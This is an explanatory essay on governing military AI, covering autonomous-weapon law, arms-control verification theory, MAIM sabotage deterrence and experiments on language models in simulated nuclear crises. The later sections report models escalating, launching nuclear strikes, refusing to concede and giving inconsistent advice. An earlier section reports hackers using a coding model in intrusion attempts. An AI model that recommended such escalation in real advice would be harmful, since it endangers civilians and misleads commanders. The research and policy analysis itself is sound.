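# Can AI in warfare and security be governed without a technical solution?

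## What is being governed, and what would count as a technical solution

Military and security uses of artificial intelligence (AI) range from software that sorts satellite images to drones that choose their own targets. General-purpose models that help a company write code can also help an intruder break into its network. Governments, armed forces and AI companies try to contain these dangers with treaties, declarations, military orders and terms of use. Engineers try to build systems that fail less often, refuse harmful requests, or leave evidence that an outsider can check. None of that engineering is finished. Governing without a technical solution means relying on the rules until it is, or indefinitely if some of these problems have no technical solution, an argument with a long history in arms control.

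The word "AI" causes a good deal of confusion. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that armies use or plan to use and finds that an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. Bias based on people's appearance is a serious worry for a face-recognition database, but it hardly matters for software that transcribes intercepted audio, which is more likely to fail by flagging an innocent local expression as suspicious.

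### Weapons, advice and misuse

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls a weapon autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors pick up heat, shape, speed, sound or a radio signal, the system compares the reading with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the strike. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, for example, loiters over an area, homes in on a radar signal and destroys the radar, and the person who launched it need not know which radar that will be. A weapon can meet the definition without AI, as a landmine does in a crude way. A drone that a pilot aims by video link does not meet it, no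 matter how much software helps to steer it.

The line is harder to draw when a person has only partly chosen the target. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a UN body that drafts text on these weapons. Hours before it adopted its report in September 2026, its chair put some understandings on record, according to the UN transcript. Under these, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that is sent against a whole category of objects and selects which ones to hit. A weapon sent against a particular formation that the attackers chose themselves is a different case.

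Decision-support systems sort intelligence and propose targets or plans, but they don't use force themselves. A person decides, at least formally, whether to act on the proposals. Lavender, which the Israeli military has used, gives each person in its database a score based on phone calls, messaging records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. It then ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the details are somewhat uncertain.

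The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes landmines but excludes decision-support tools such as Lavender. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the reverse. It proposes extra oversight for any system that cannot function without machine learning and that helps to direct lethal force, with or without a human in charge. Its examples include Lavender, but the early Harpy, whose tracking is simple and predictable, falls outside its concerns. Both choices make sense, since the ICRC is concerned about the lack of human control and the paper focuses on unpredictable models. However, a treaty on autonomous weapons, as the expert group characterises them, would not cover Lavender.

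With AI-enabled threats, the problem is the user's intentions. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, a coding tool not built as a weapon, in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. A similar worry in biology is that a model could coach someone with little laboratory training through making or altering a pathogen. The law of war may not apply to such threats at all, because the attacker could be a criminal, a spy or a lone individual in peacetime, and the people best placed to stop the attack may work for a software company.

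### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the body of rules that applies in armed conflict, puts three main duties on anyone who plans or launches an attack. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution means checking the target, choosing the weapon and method that will hurt the fewest civilians, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful.

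People make all of these judgements beforehand, about a particular attack, which is harder when they cannot foresee the weapon's effects. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger it, or precisely when and where. The commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and time it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, for example, is a lawful target during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards, though it looks the same throughout. A tank or a warship is much easier to judge because its status does not change. People are the hardest case. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like a soldier about to raise one to fire.

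The ICRC concludes from this that using a weapon nobody can understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing, which existing law already forbids. It is also campaigning for a new treaty, which not every government supports. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript from September 2026, Russia accepted that humanitarian law applies in full, saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and argued that autonomous weapons can bring humanitarian advantages. Nobody at the conference disputed the existing duties, and the disagreement is over whether they are enough by themselves.

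### Three different things an engineer could fix

A technical solution for military AI can mean at least three things: reliability, misuse safeguards or verification. Solving one does little to solve the others.

Reliability means that the system does what its users and the law require, including in untested conditions. It has two parts, a low failure rate and behaviour that people can predict in a particular situation, and a commander needs both. Machine learning systems are hard to predict because they can be brittle. Their performance can drop sharply and quickly when their surroundings differ from their training data, sometimes in ways a person would think trivial. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical targeting model, trained in forests, that misidentifies vehicles in a desert without its commanders noticing.

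The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals under ten hours of film at cinema speed, and they doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers probably pick still images for their variety. The total also doesn't show how many kinds of terrain, weather and disguise the frames cover, which matters more. Testing has a further limit in war, where an enemy is trying to jam, hack or fool the sensors. The expert group's July 2026 draft included requirements for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep both.

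Suppose engineers build a weapon that hits a certain model of troop carrier every time and never misfires. A commander can still send it down a road where civilian vehicles fit the same profile, or let it strike a real troop carrier parked beside a crowded market. Either attack would be unlawful even though the weapon worked perfectly. The law places some duties on the person who launches the weapon, and improving the weapon does not fulfill them.

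A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from using an AI model for harm. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict who gets access. Making a model more reliable doesn't replace these safeguards and can increase the harm from misuse, since a coding model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to attackers as well as defenders. The safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can no longer cut off a user's access or enforce a filter. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem. The ICRC warns that armed groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists might use them too.

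Verification covers the ways one state can check that another is keeping an agreement. It is easily confused with reliability because both involve inspecting a system. But an army can test reliability to its own satisfaction, while a state that wants its compliance verified has to convince a rival that lacks the army's access and has good reason to expect a trick.

The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module that lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. If a state promised to keep a human in charge of every strike, fitted no such module, and obeyed the law, its enemy still couldn't tell from across the front line. The drones would look like anyone else's, and the enemy couldn't see the software and standing orders that restrained them. Inspecting the software would help, but an inspector would still have to trust that every drone ran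 the same version, and governments resist even opening the software. According to the United Nations transcript, when the expert group finished its text, Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

### The rules on offer

Governments have several ways to respond, and each leans on a different piece of missing engineering.

The most ambitious proposals are bans on classes of weapon. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and autonomous weapons that target people. Any ban seems to call for verification, because a state that gives up a useful weapon will want to know that its rivals have given it up too. Banning unpredictable weapons also requires a way to measure predictability, which is again a reliability problem. A ban on targeting people does not require this,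 because it applies however well the weapon works.

Human-control requirements leave the weapons legal and regulate how people use them. They can limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration, and require a person who can supervise the weapon and switch it off. These rules still depend on fairly reliable machines, because nobody can control a system without a rough idea of what it will do next. They also depend on reliable people, since automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, can turn an approval step into a formality. Verification matters much more when the requirement is part of an agreement between enemies than when a state imposes it on its own forces.

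Non-binding norms seem to need no technical solution to get started, since a government can agree to them without giving anyone a right to inspect. For example, the UN OEWG (2025), a working group on cybersecurity open to all member states, recalled that states had agreed they should be guided by earlier UN reports in their use of information technology. Holding a government to such norms is harder, because someone has to show who carried out a cyberattack before anyone can complain of a breach.

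Limits on access to AI models are mainly a response to misuse. A developer might offer its most capable model only to vetted customers, or a government might control exports. Such limits depend, almost by definition, on safeguards against misuse. They are only as effective as the safeguards on the least protected comparable model, so they achieve little if an open-weight model has the same dangerous skill.

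Deterrence, finally, requires no agreement, so there is no promise to verify. A state threatens to retaliate, or makes an attack unlikely to succeed, so that an opponent decides not to try. To retaliate, the defender has to know who attacked, which can be hard after a cyberattack and harder after a disease outbreak that might be natural. A threat of retaliation also does little to deter a person with no territory and little to lose.

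### Treaties and declarations

Several of these rules could be adopted through either a treaty or a political declaration. A treaty binds the states that join it. A state that breaks it violates international law, and the others can demand that it stop and make amends. Joining usually involves a formal step such as ratification, often with a vote in parliament, and armed forces then write the rules into their manuals and training. A political declaration records what governments say they intend to do, and a government that ignores one loses reputation and trust. Declarations are appealing because they are quicker to agree and attract states that would refuse to be legally bound, but campaigners distrust them for the same reasons.

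A text's wording alone does not settle its legal form. The expert group works under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the weapons convention, or CCW). The convention has 128 parties, decides by consensus and already has binding protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group agreed its text on autonomous weapons without deciding the text's legal form. Parts of it use "must", but Türkiye told the group that it reads those passages as restating each state's existing obligations. After a conference in November 2026, Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that the experts are to recommend a legal form in 2028.

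A treaty also doesn't bind states that haven't joined it. Türkiye, for example, has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that sets out many of the rules on attacks. Customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as law, fills much of that gap. In the ICRC's view, it includes the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A binding treaty may also have no inspection system, as with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons outright.

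## The arguments for and against governing without a technical fix

The phrase "no technical solution" comes from the nuclear arms race. Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, and Herbert York, a former chief scientist at the Pentagon, used it in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (*Scientific American*, October 1964). They observed that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while American security had shrunk. In the early 1950s a Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties, a few years later tens of millions, and by 1964 perhaps a hundred million. The Soviet Union was in the same position or a worse one. Wiesner and York's "considered professional judgment" was that this dilemma had no technical solution, and that looking for one in science and technology alone would make it worse.

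They were thinking mainly of defence. In the Battle of Britain, shooting down a tenth of the attackers was enough to win, because at that rate an average bomber delivered only about ten loads before it was shot down. An attacker with thermonuclear missiles can easily have ten for every important target, so a defence that lets one in ten through has failed. Defenders also start late, because they can't design a defence without knowing something about the weapon it has to stop. The United States learned this from Nike-Zeus, a system meant to shoot down incoming warheads one by one. Missile designers developed decoys and rockets that released several warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned Nike-Zeus before it was ready.

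The editors' summary in Scientific American's *Volume 211, Issue 4* (1964) went further than Wiesner and York's article, telling readers that there could be no technical solution to "the problem of national security". Wiesner and York were writing about one arms race and were optimistic about a way out. They wanted a ban on all nuclear tests and hoped that the policing and inspection procedures nearly agreed in Geneva would build enough confidence for disarmament, so their political solution included a good deal of technology.

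Four years later, the ecologist Garrett Hardin borrowed the phrase in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values. Some problems have no such solution. For example, nobody can be sure of winning at noughts and crosses against an opponent who understands the game, except by hitting the opponent or falsifying the score. Hardin's main example was a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps nearly all of the profit, while the damage from overgrazing is shared by all the herdsmen, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

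Hardin left open whether Wiesner and York were right about the arms race. His own subject was population growth, and he wanted to take away people's freedom to decide how many children to have, which is a good reason not to adopt his remedies wholesale. He was also too pessimistic about commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described farmers and villagers who had looked after shared resources for generations under rules they made themselves. But they did watch each other and punish people who broke the rules.

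### Does the idea carry over to AI?

The arms-race part carries over fairly well. If one army's weapons pick targets in seconds, its rival will feel pressure to remove the pause for a human decision from its own, and neither army ends up safer. More reliable weapons would not end that contest, because two armies with perfectly reliable fast weapons would still have to fear each other.

The pessimism about defence applies less well to AI, since it depended on the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb. A city that shoots down nine of every ten drones sent against it may suffer badly, but most of it will still be standing. Partial technical solutions are possible for the misuse of AI models, because a company can reduce the problem somewhat by making its own model harder to misuse, without anyone else's agreement.

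In 1964, Wiesner and York treated the lack of a technical solution as the reason to negotiate. People now often argue that the lack of one for military AI means negotiation must fail, since nobody can check whether a rival is complying. Both arguments could be right, because engineers might be unable to end an arms race and also, for now, unable to supply the inspections that an agreement needs.

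### When rivals can agree

The debate usually starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms purely to protect itself looks threatening to its neighbours, who arm in response, leaving everybody poorer and no safer. An agreement to stop would leave them all better off, yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the obvious explanation, can't be the whole one, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

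Their answer is that inspectors see too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its radar is, how thick the walls are and how many soldiers guard it, which is just what an attacker would want to know. Coe and Vaynman built a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The arming state keeps its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

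Here k is the cost of a secret weapons programme, λ the chance that it succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects it. W is what the cheating side could expect once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward the cheating side stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is exposed, either because the new weapons appear or because the other side detects the programme first.

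This sets a minimum for τ. The danger of revealing too much sets a maximum, because beyond some point the watching state would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspectors could look harder.

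Iraq is their most vivid case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The places the inspectors most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. Meanwhile the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq could not give inspectors full access without endangering Saddam, the United States had no way to assure him that inspections would not be used against him, and the 2003 invasion followed.

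Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in disarmament talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though they don't claim that the trade-off explains all of that spending. They chose the three settings because they differ widely in period, weapons and states. This makes the pattern more convincing, but three settings can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

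### Technologies that look alike

Inspection is harder still when a weapon resembles something harmless. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) separates two features of a technology that people tend to lump together as "dual use". The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military and civilian versions apart, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and businesses use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets a close look would expose. The paper sorts 24 weapon technologies by these features and compares the results with the history of negotiations.

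| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Few obstacles to agreement |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Chemical weapons, nuclear material | Agreements with close inspection or a narrow scope |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, combat aircraft | Agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
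| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row a "dead zone" and expect military AI to end up in it. The features that make a system military may be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need to see its inner workings. Few governments would allow that, because the same methods will be used across much of the economy and the armed forces. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that nuclear inspectors could count neutrons to tell apart two missiles that looked identical from outside, but AI offers no comparable physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

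The table describes a real pattern, but the forecast for AI is an extrapolation from drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and that rule would mostly have excluded AI too. The bottom row also has only five entries, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though one with serious verification problems. So states can sign an agreement in the dead zone, but it's much less clear whether they will keep it.

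A technology can also move from one row to another. In the early 1960s, American analysts had trouble telling Soviet military missiles from space rockets because both stood on similar launch pads. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos and easy to distinguish. Armies might similarly confine some autonomous weapons to distinctive vehicles or places, but they may not want to.

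Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting and monitoring how states use technologies in the dead zone, instead of which ones they own. The drawback is that monitors discover violations only after the damage is done. With autonomous weapons, outsiders can often see that a drone hit an ambulance or flew into a forbidden area, but not whether a person or the software chose the target. A rule that a person must choose the target is therefore much harder to check this way than a rule about what armies may hit.

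### An illustration of why punishment matters

Suppose that a state gets 0 if it keeps a promise, gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if it cheats and the other side catches it. The chance of its getting caught is p. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pL. Keeping the promise pays when that amount is below zero, which is the same as

p > G/(G + L).

In an invented example, a state gains G = 3 if it cheats undetected, loses L = 1 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it keeps its promise. Keeping the promise is then the better choice only if the chance of detection, p, is above 0.75. If the most intrusive inspection the state will accept gives p = 0.5, cheating is worth 1 on average and no deal is possible. Raising the penalty L to 5 lowers the threshold to 0.375 and makes cheating worth −1 at the same p, so a deal becomes possible even though the inspectors are no better.

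So an agreement can still work with weak verification if the penalty for cheating is large enough or the gain from it is small enough. With G still at 3, the penalty has to be above 3 when the chance of detection is one in two, above 12 when it is one in five, and above 57 when it is one in twenty. If good defences or a less ambitious rule cut G to 0.5, the original penalty of 1 is enough as long as the chance of detection is above one in three.

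The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could be common with unreliable weapons. A drone that strikes the wrong target by mistake may look like a deliberate violation. If an honest state has a probability q of being wrongly punished, the threshold becomes (G + qL)/(G + L). With G = 3, L = 5 and q = 0.3, it rises from 0.375 to about 0.56, so the deal with p = 0.5 no longer holds. A larger penalty would restore the incentive to comply, but an honest state would then face a larger undeserved punishment and might refuse to join. Weapon reliability therefore affects whether an agreement works, even if its terms don't cover reliability.

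The harder question is whether anyone would impose the penalty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront opponents who cheat and keeps observing agreements long after those opponents have stopped. If so, L is small in practice, whatever penalty a treaty specifies. Governments also have a reason to keep quiet about a violation because, as Coe and Vaynman note, publishing the evidence can make the next one harder to detect.

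None of this applies if the rivals won't negotiate. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats their willingness to do so as a question to answer before asking how to enforce a deal.

### Should unpredictable weapons be banned?

Even if we know the conditions for agreement, we still have to decide which rules are worth having. Campaigners for a ban start by arguing that machine learning is brittle and that an enemy can deliberately exploit this. The Nike-Zeus missile defense system contained no machine learning, but it failed in a similar way, because its engineers were still working on one problem while missile designers were replacing it with another. If opponents can always keep adapting like this, testing can never make a weapon that uses machine learning fully predictable. The safe course would then be to ban unpredictable weapons, as the ICRC proposes.

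The best reply is that people can limit the harm an unpredictable weapon does without making it predictable. An anti-ship weapon that sometimes mistakes one warship for another does little harm to civilians if it searches for half an hour over a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. Armies already accept unpredictability in shells that scatter and soldiers who panic. A commander needs a reliable upper limit on the harm, and restricting the place and duration of the attack can provide one as well as better software can.

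This is a strong argument for letting some autonomous weapons operate under restrictions. It is weaker in towns, where the commander has no empty area to choose, and weaker still for weapons that target people, since a person's status can change in a moment. The argument from unpredictability therefore supports a narrower ban than it first appears to. That argument also doesn't establish that rivals would obey the ban, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how predictable a weapon is, so p would probably be low.

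### Is existing law enough?

Some governments argue that no new rule is needed because the law already binds the people who use a weapon. This argument has considerable merit, since firing blindly is already unlawful and commanders cannot transfer their duties to a software maker.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the classic objection to autonomous weapons, now called the responsibility gap, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can rightly answer for the deaths in it, and that nobody can when a truly autonomous weapon does the killing. The programmers could not foresee what the machine would do, and may have warned the buyers about that. The commander's orders did not determine which target it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons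 at all.

Defenders of existing law reply that the commander chose to launch something unpredictable and can be held responsible for that choice, much as a driver is responsible for taking out a car with bad brakes. Sparrow had considered this argument and thought it unfair to blame officers for acts they could not control. The disagreement is partly about how autonomous the weapon is. Someone who launches a weapon that only homes in on radars knows quite well what it will hit, so there is little gap in responsibility.

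The law does leave a gap in punishment, however. Prosecutors of war crimes must generally prove intent or knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless may escape conviction, even though the state still owes compensation. Governments could narrow that gap by naming in advance the officer responsible for each weapon and limiting where and how long it operates. Neither step requires an engineering breakthrough, so both could be taken today. The weapon would still need to be roughly predictable, or the officer would only be a scapegoat.

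### Could limits cost civilian lives?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case from the other side in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, and that it feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed strike against coded rules and blocks those that fail. He wanted robots to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly, and he pointed to a US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of the troops admitted mistreating civilians. If machines could beat that record, he reasoned, banning them would lead to more deaths.

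The argument is sound if its condition is met, and people who oppose autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds should want to know whether it is. But Arkin's governor can only apply rules to the sensor data it receives. If a farmer with a spade is misidentified as a fighter with a rifle, the governor will approve the strike because of that error. Arkin favoured a moratorium until machines met his standard, so his position is closer to the campaigners' than the usual summary of it suggests.

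The best reply is that better weapons may lead to more attacks. Suppose a new system halves the civilian deaths in each strike but makes strikes so cheap and quick that an army carries out three times as many. Total civilian deaths then rise by half. The technology does not determine whether this happens, since commanders can use better aim to spare bystanders or to attack people they would previously have left alone. Another problem is that Arkin compared a robot with an unaided soldier. Software that can warn a soldier against a strike, but cannot launch one, might provide much of the same benefit, and a limit on autonomous weapons would still allow it.

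### Sabotage in place of agreement

If agreements are so hard to check, states might rely on threats instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They are concerned with superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which could give one country overwhelming power. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively pursues such dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which should deter states from trying.

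In the illustration, sabotage provides a large L without a signed agreement. Fujimoto and Benz count MAIM as a form of arms control, which stretches the term, because the threat does not depend on consent. The other half of the inequality remains, because the saboteur still has to know what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its inventors admit.

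Nuclear deterrence is more forgiving of error because a nuclear attack is impossible to miss and retaliation comes afterwards. Sabotage has to happen before a rival's AI project succeeds, so it relies on an estimate of the threat. If the estimate is too low, the project succeeds, and if it is too high, one country attacks another's data centres over research that was no threat, and the victim may retaliate.

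*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence, compares MAIM with an older proposal for an agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Both assume that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Wildeford also doubts MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Defenders of MAIM answer that the danger exists without it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that any superpower would act if a rival were turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It says countries would threaten sabotage even without a doctrine, so it is better to add stabilising measures and make the threats predictable. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the tension. But it doesn't make rivals' AI programmes easier to observe, and a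 doctrine could make governments readier to act on poor intelligence.

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores a gentler alternative, in which the United States would convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. This promise is hard to make believable. A government that breaks a promise usually damages its reputation, but an overwhelmingly powerful country might no longer care about that. Its leaders, or their intentions, might also have changed by then. Patell and Guest accept that restraint is hard to prove if rivals are certain that America will gain such power. They think it is more feasible if rivals are unsure, which is more likely, because modest reassurance might then be enough to stop them from starting a war.

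### The numbers that theory cannot supply

These arguments show which quantities matter but not how large they are. Nobody can work out from the inequality how much an army would gain by secretly removing human control of its drones, or how severely its rivals would punish it. Even the governments involved may guess wrongly, as American officials did about Iraq's reasons for keeping inspectors out. Past agreements offer some evidence, since governments have had to accept weak checks before.

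Arkin's case for autonomous weapons depends on how often machines make mistakes that soldiers would not, and vice versa. The case for human control depends on whether a tired officer with a long list of proposed targets notices the machine's errors or just approves the targets. Researchers can test some of this in experiments.

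## Experiments on AI models and on the people who oversee them

Researchers can measure, up to a point, how often a machine gets things wrong and how often the person supervising it notices. They can put one problem to a model hundreds of times, or change a single detail and see whether the answer changes. They can also deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. An army at war can't easily do any of this, so experiments are worth examining closely even though they are artificial.

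Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Armed forces are starting to use these models for analysis and planning, and a model that tends to favour escalation could affect which options a commander sees. A chatbot is unlikely to launch a nuclear weapon, because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of these weapons.

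### Language models in invented nuclear crises

This line of research grew quickly after *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender, through protests,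 sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached a limited nuclear strike or a higher rung of the ladder, and in 76 per cent at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the top of the ladder. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario that warned each side that the other was about to strike first.

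Eight of the options involved giving ground, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of them in 329 turns, even when losing badly. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which happened about 7 per cent of the time.

There are reasons to discount these alarming figures somewhat. The 95 per cent probably overstates actual nuclear use a little, because two of the options ranked above the limited strike are threats, and a model could jump straight to one without firing anything. More importantly, the rules rewarded aggression. Territory shifted towards whichever side made the more escalatory move, and a big enough lead won the game outright. The briefings also encouraged aggression. One warned that looking weak would drive away allies, and another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". People playing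 under those rules would probably have escalated too, but Payne didn't test any in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with national security experts, in a wargame between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

The rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently under them. Two copies of GPT-5.2 once played each other for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against the other models and rarely crossed the nuclear line. In games with a deadline, it crossed the line every time and won six out of eight. Payne set the deadline games in different crises from the open-ended ones, so the change of scenario may account for part of the difference. Still, a defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games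 without a deadline would have concluded that it was, if anything, too timid.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. They put every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike.

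The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM were at opposite ends of that range, so a buyer can infer little from a model's country of origin. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Every model recommended a nuclear strike less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

A third experiment shows how much the wording of a task can matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for a single move at the end of an invented struggle over resources. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, launching them guaranteed victory, and the other side could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every version, including one where their side was already certain to win.

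Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant, and its answer depended on the language of the question. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. When asked in English, it launched 37 per cent of the time if told to reason in Japanese and 93 per cent if told to reason in English, more than double the rate without any such instruction. Someone writing instructions for a military system could add a line like that without much thought.

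Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A launch in the game is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would recommend in a real crisis, but better evidence that its recommendation can change for reasons unrelated to strategy.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with these results:

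| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis game, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Long crisis game with a deadline | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Less than 2% of answers, not counting threats |
| Touchent | One move, with certain victory and no retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

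The rows measure slightly different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question offers only one. But Touchent also allowed only one move, so the number of chances can't explain the gap between the last two rows. It makes little sense to ask how aggressive GPT-5.2 is in general. A government that approves a model for military planning would have to approve it for specific instructions, options and kinds of crisis, and test it again whenever any of these change.

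### The same question, asked five times

A model can also change its answer when nothing of substance has changed. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25 per cent. For almost a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

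The answers are more consistent than random guessing, which would produce five matching picks from five options only once in 625 tries, but they are far from what a commander needs. A model's advice can be reasonable on average and still be too unpredictable to rely on. If two staff officers put the same crisis to the same model an hour apart, the model might advise one to threaten a nuclear strike and the other to negotiate. If neither knows about the other's answer, each is likely to take their own as the model's considered view, when it is closer to a random draw.

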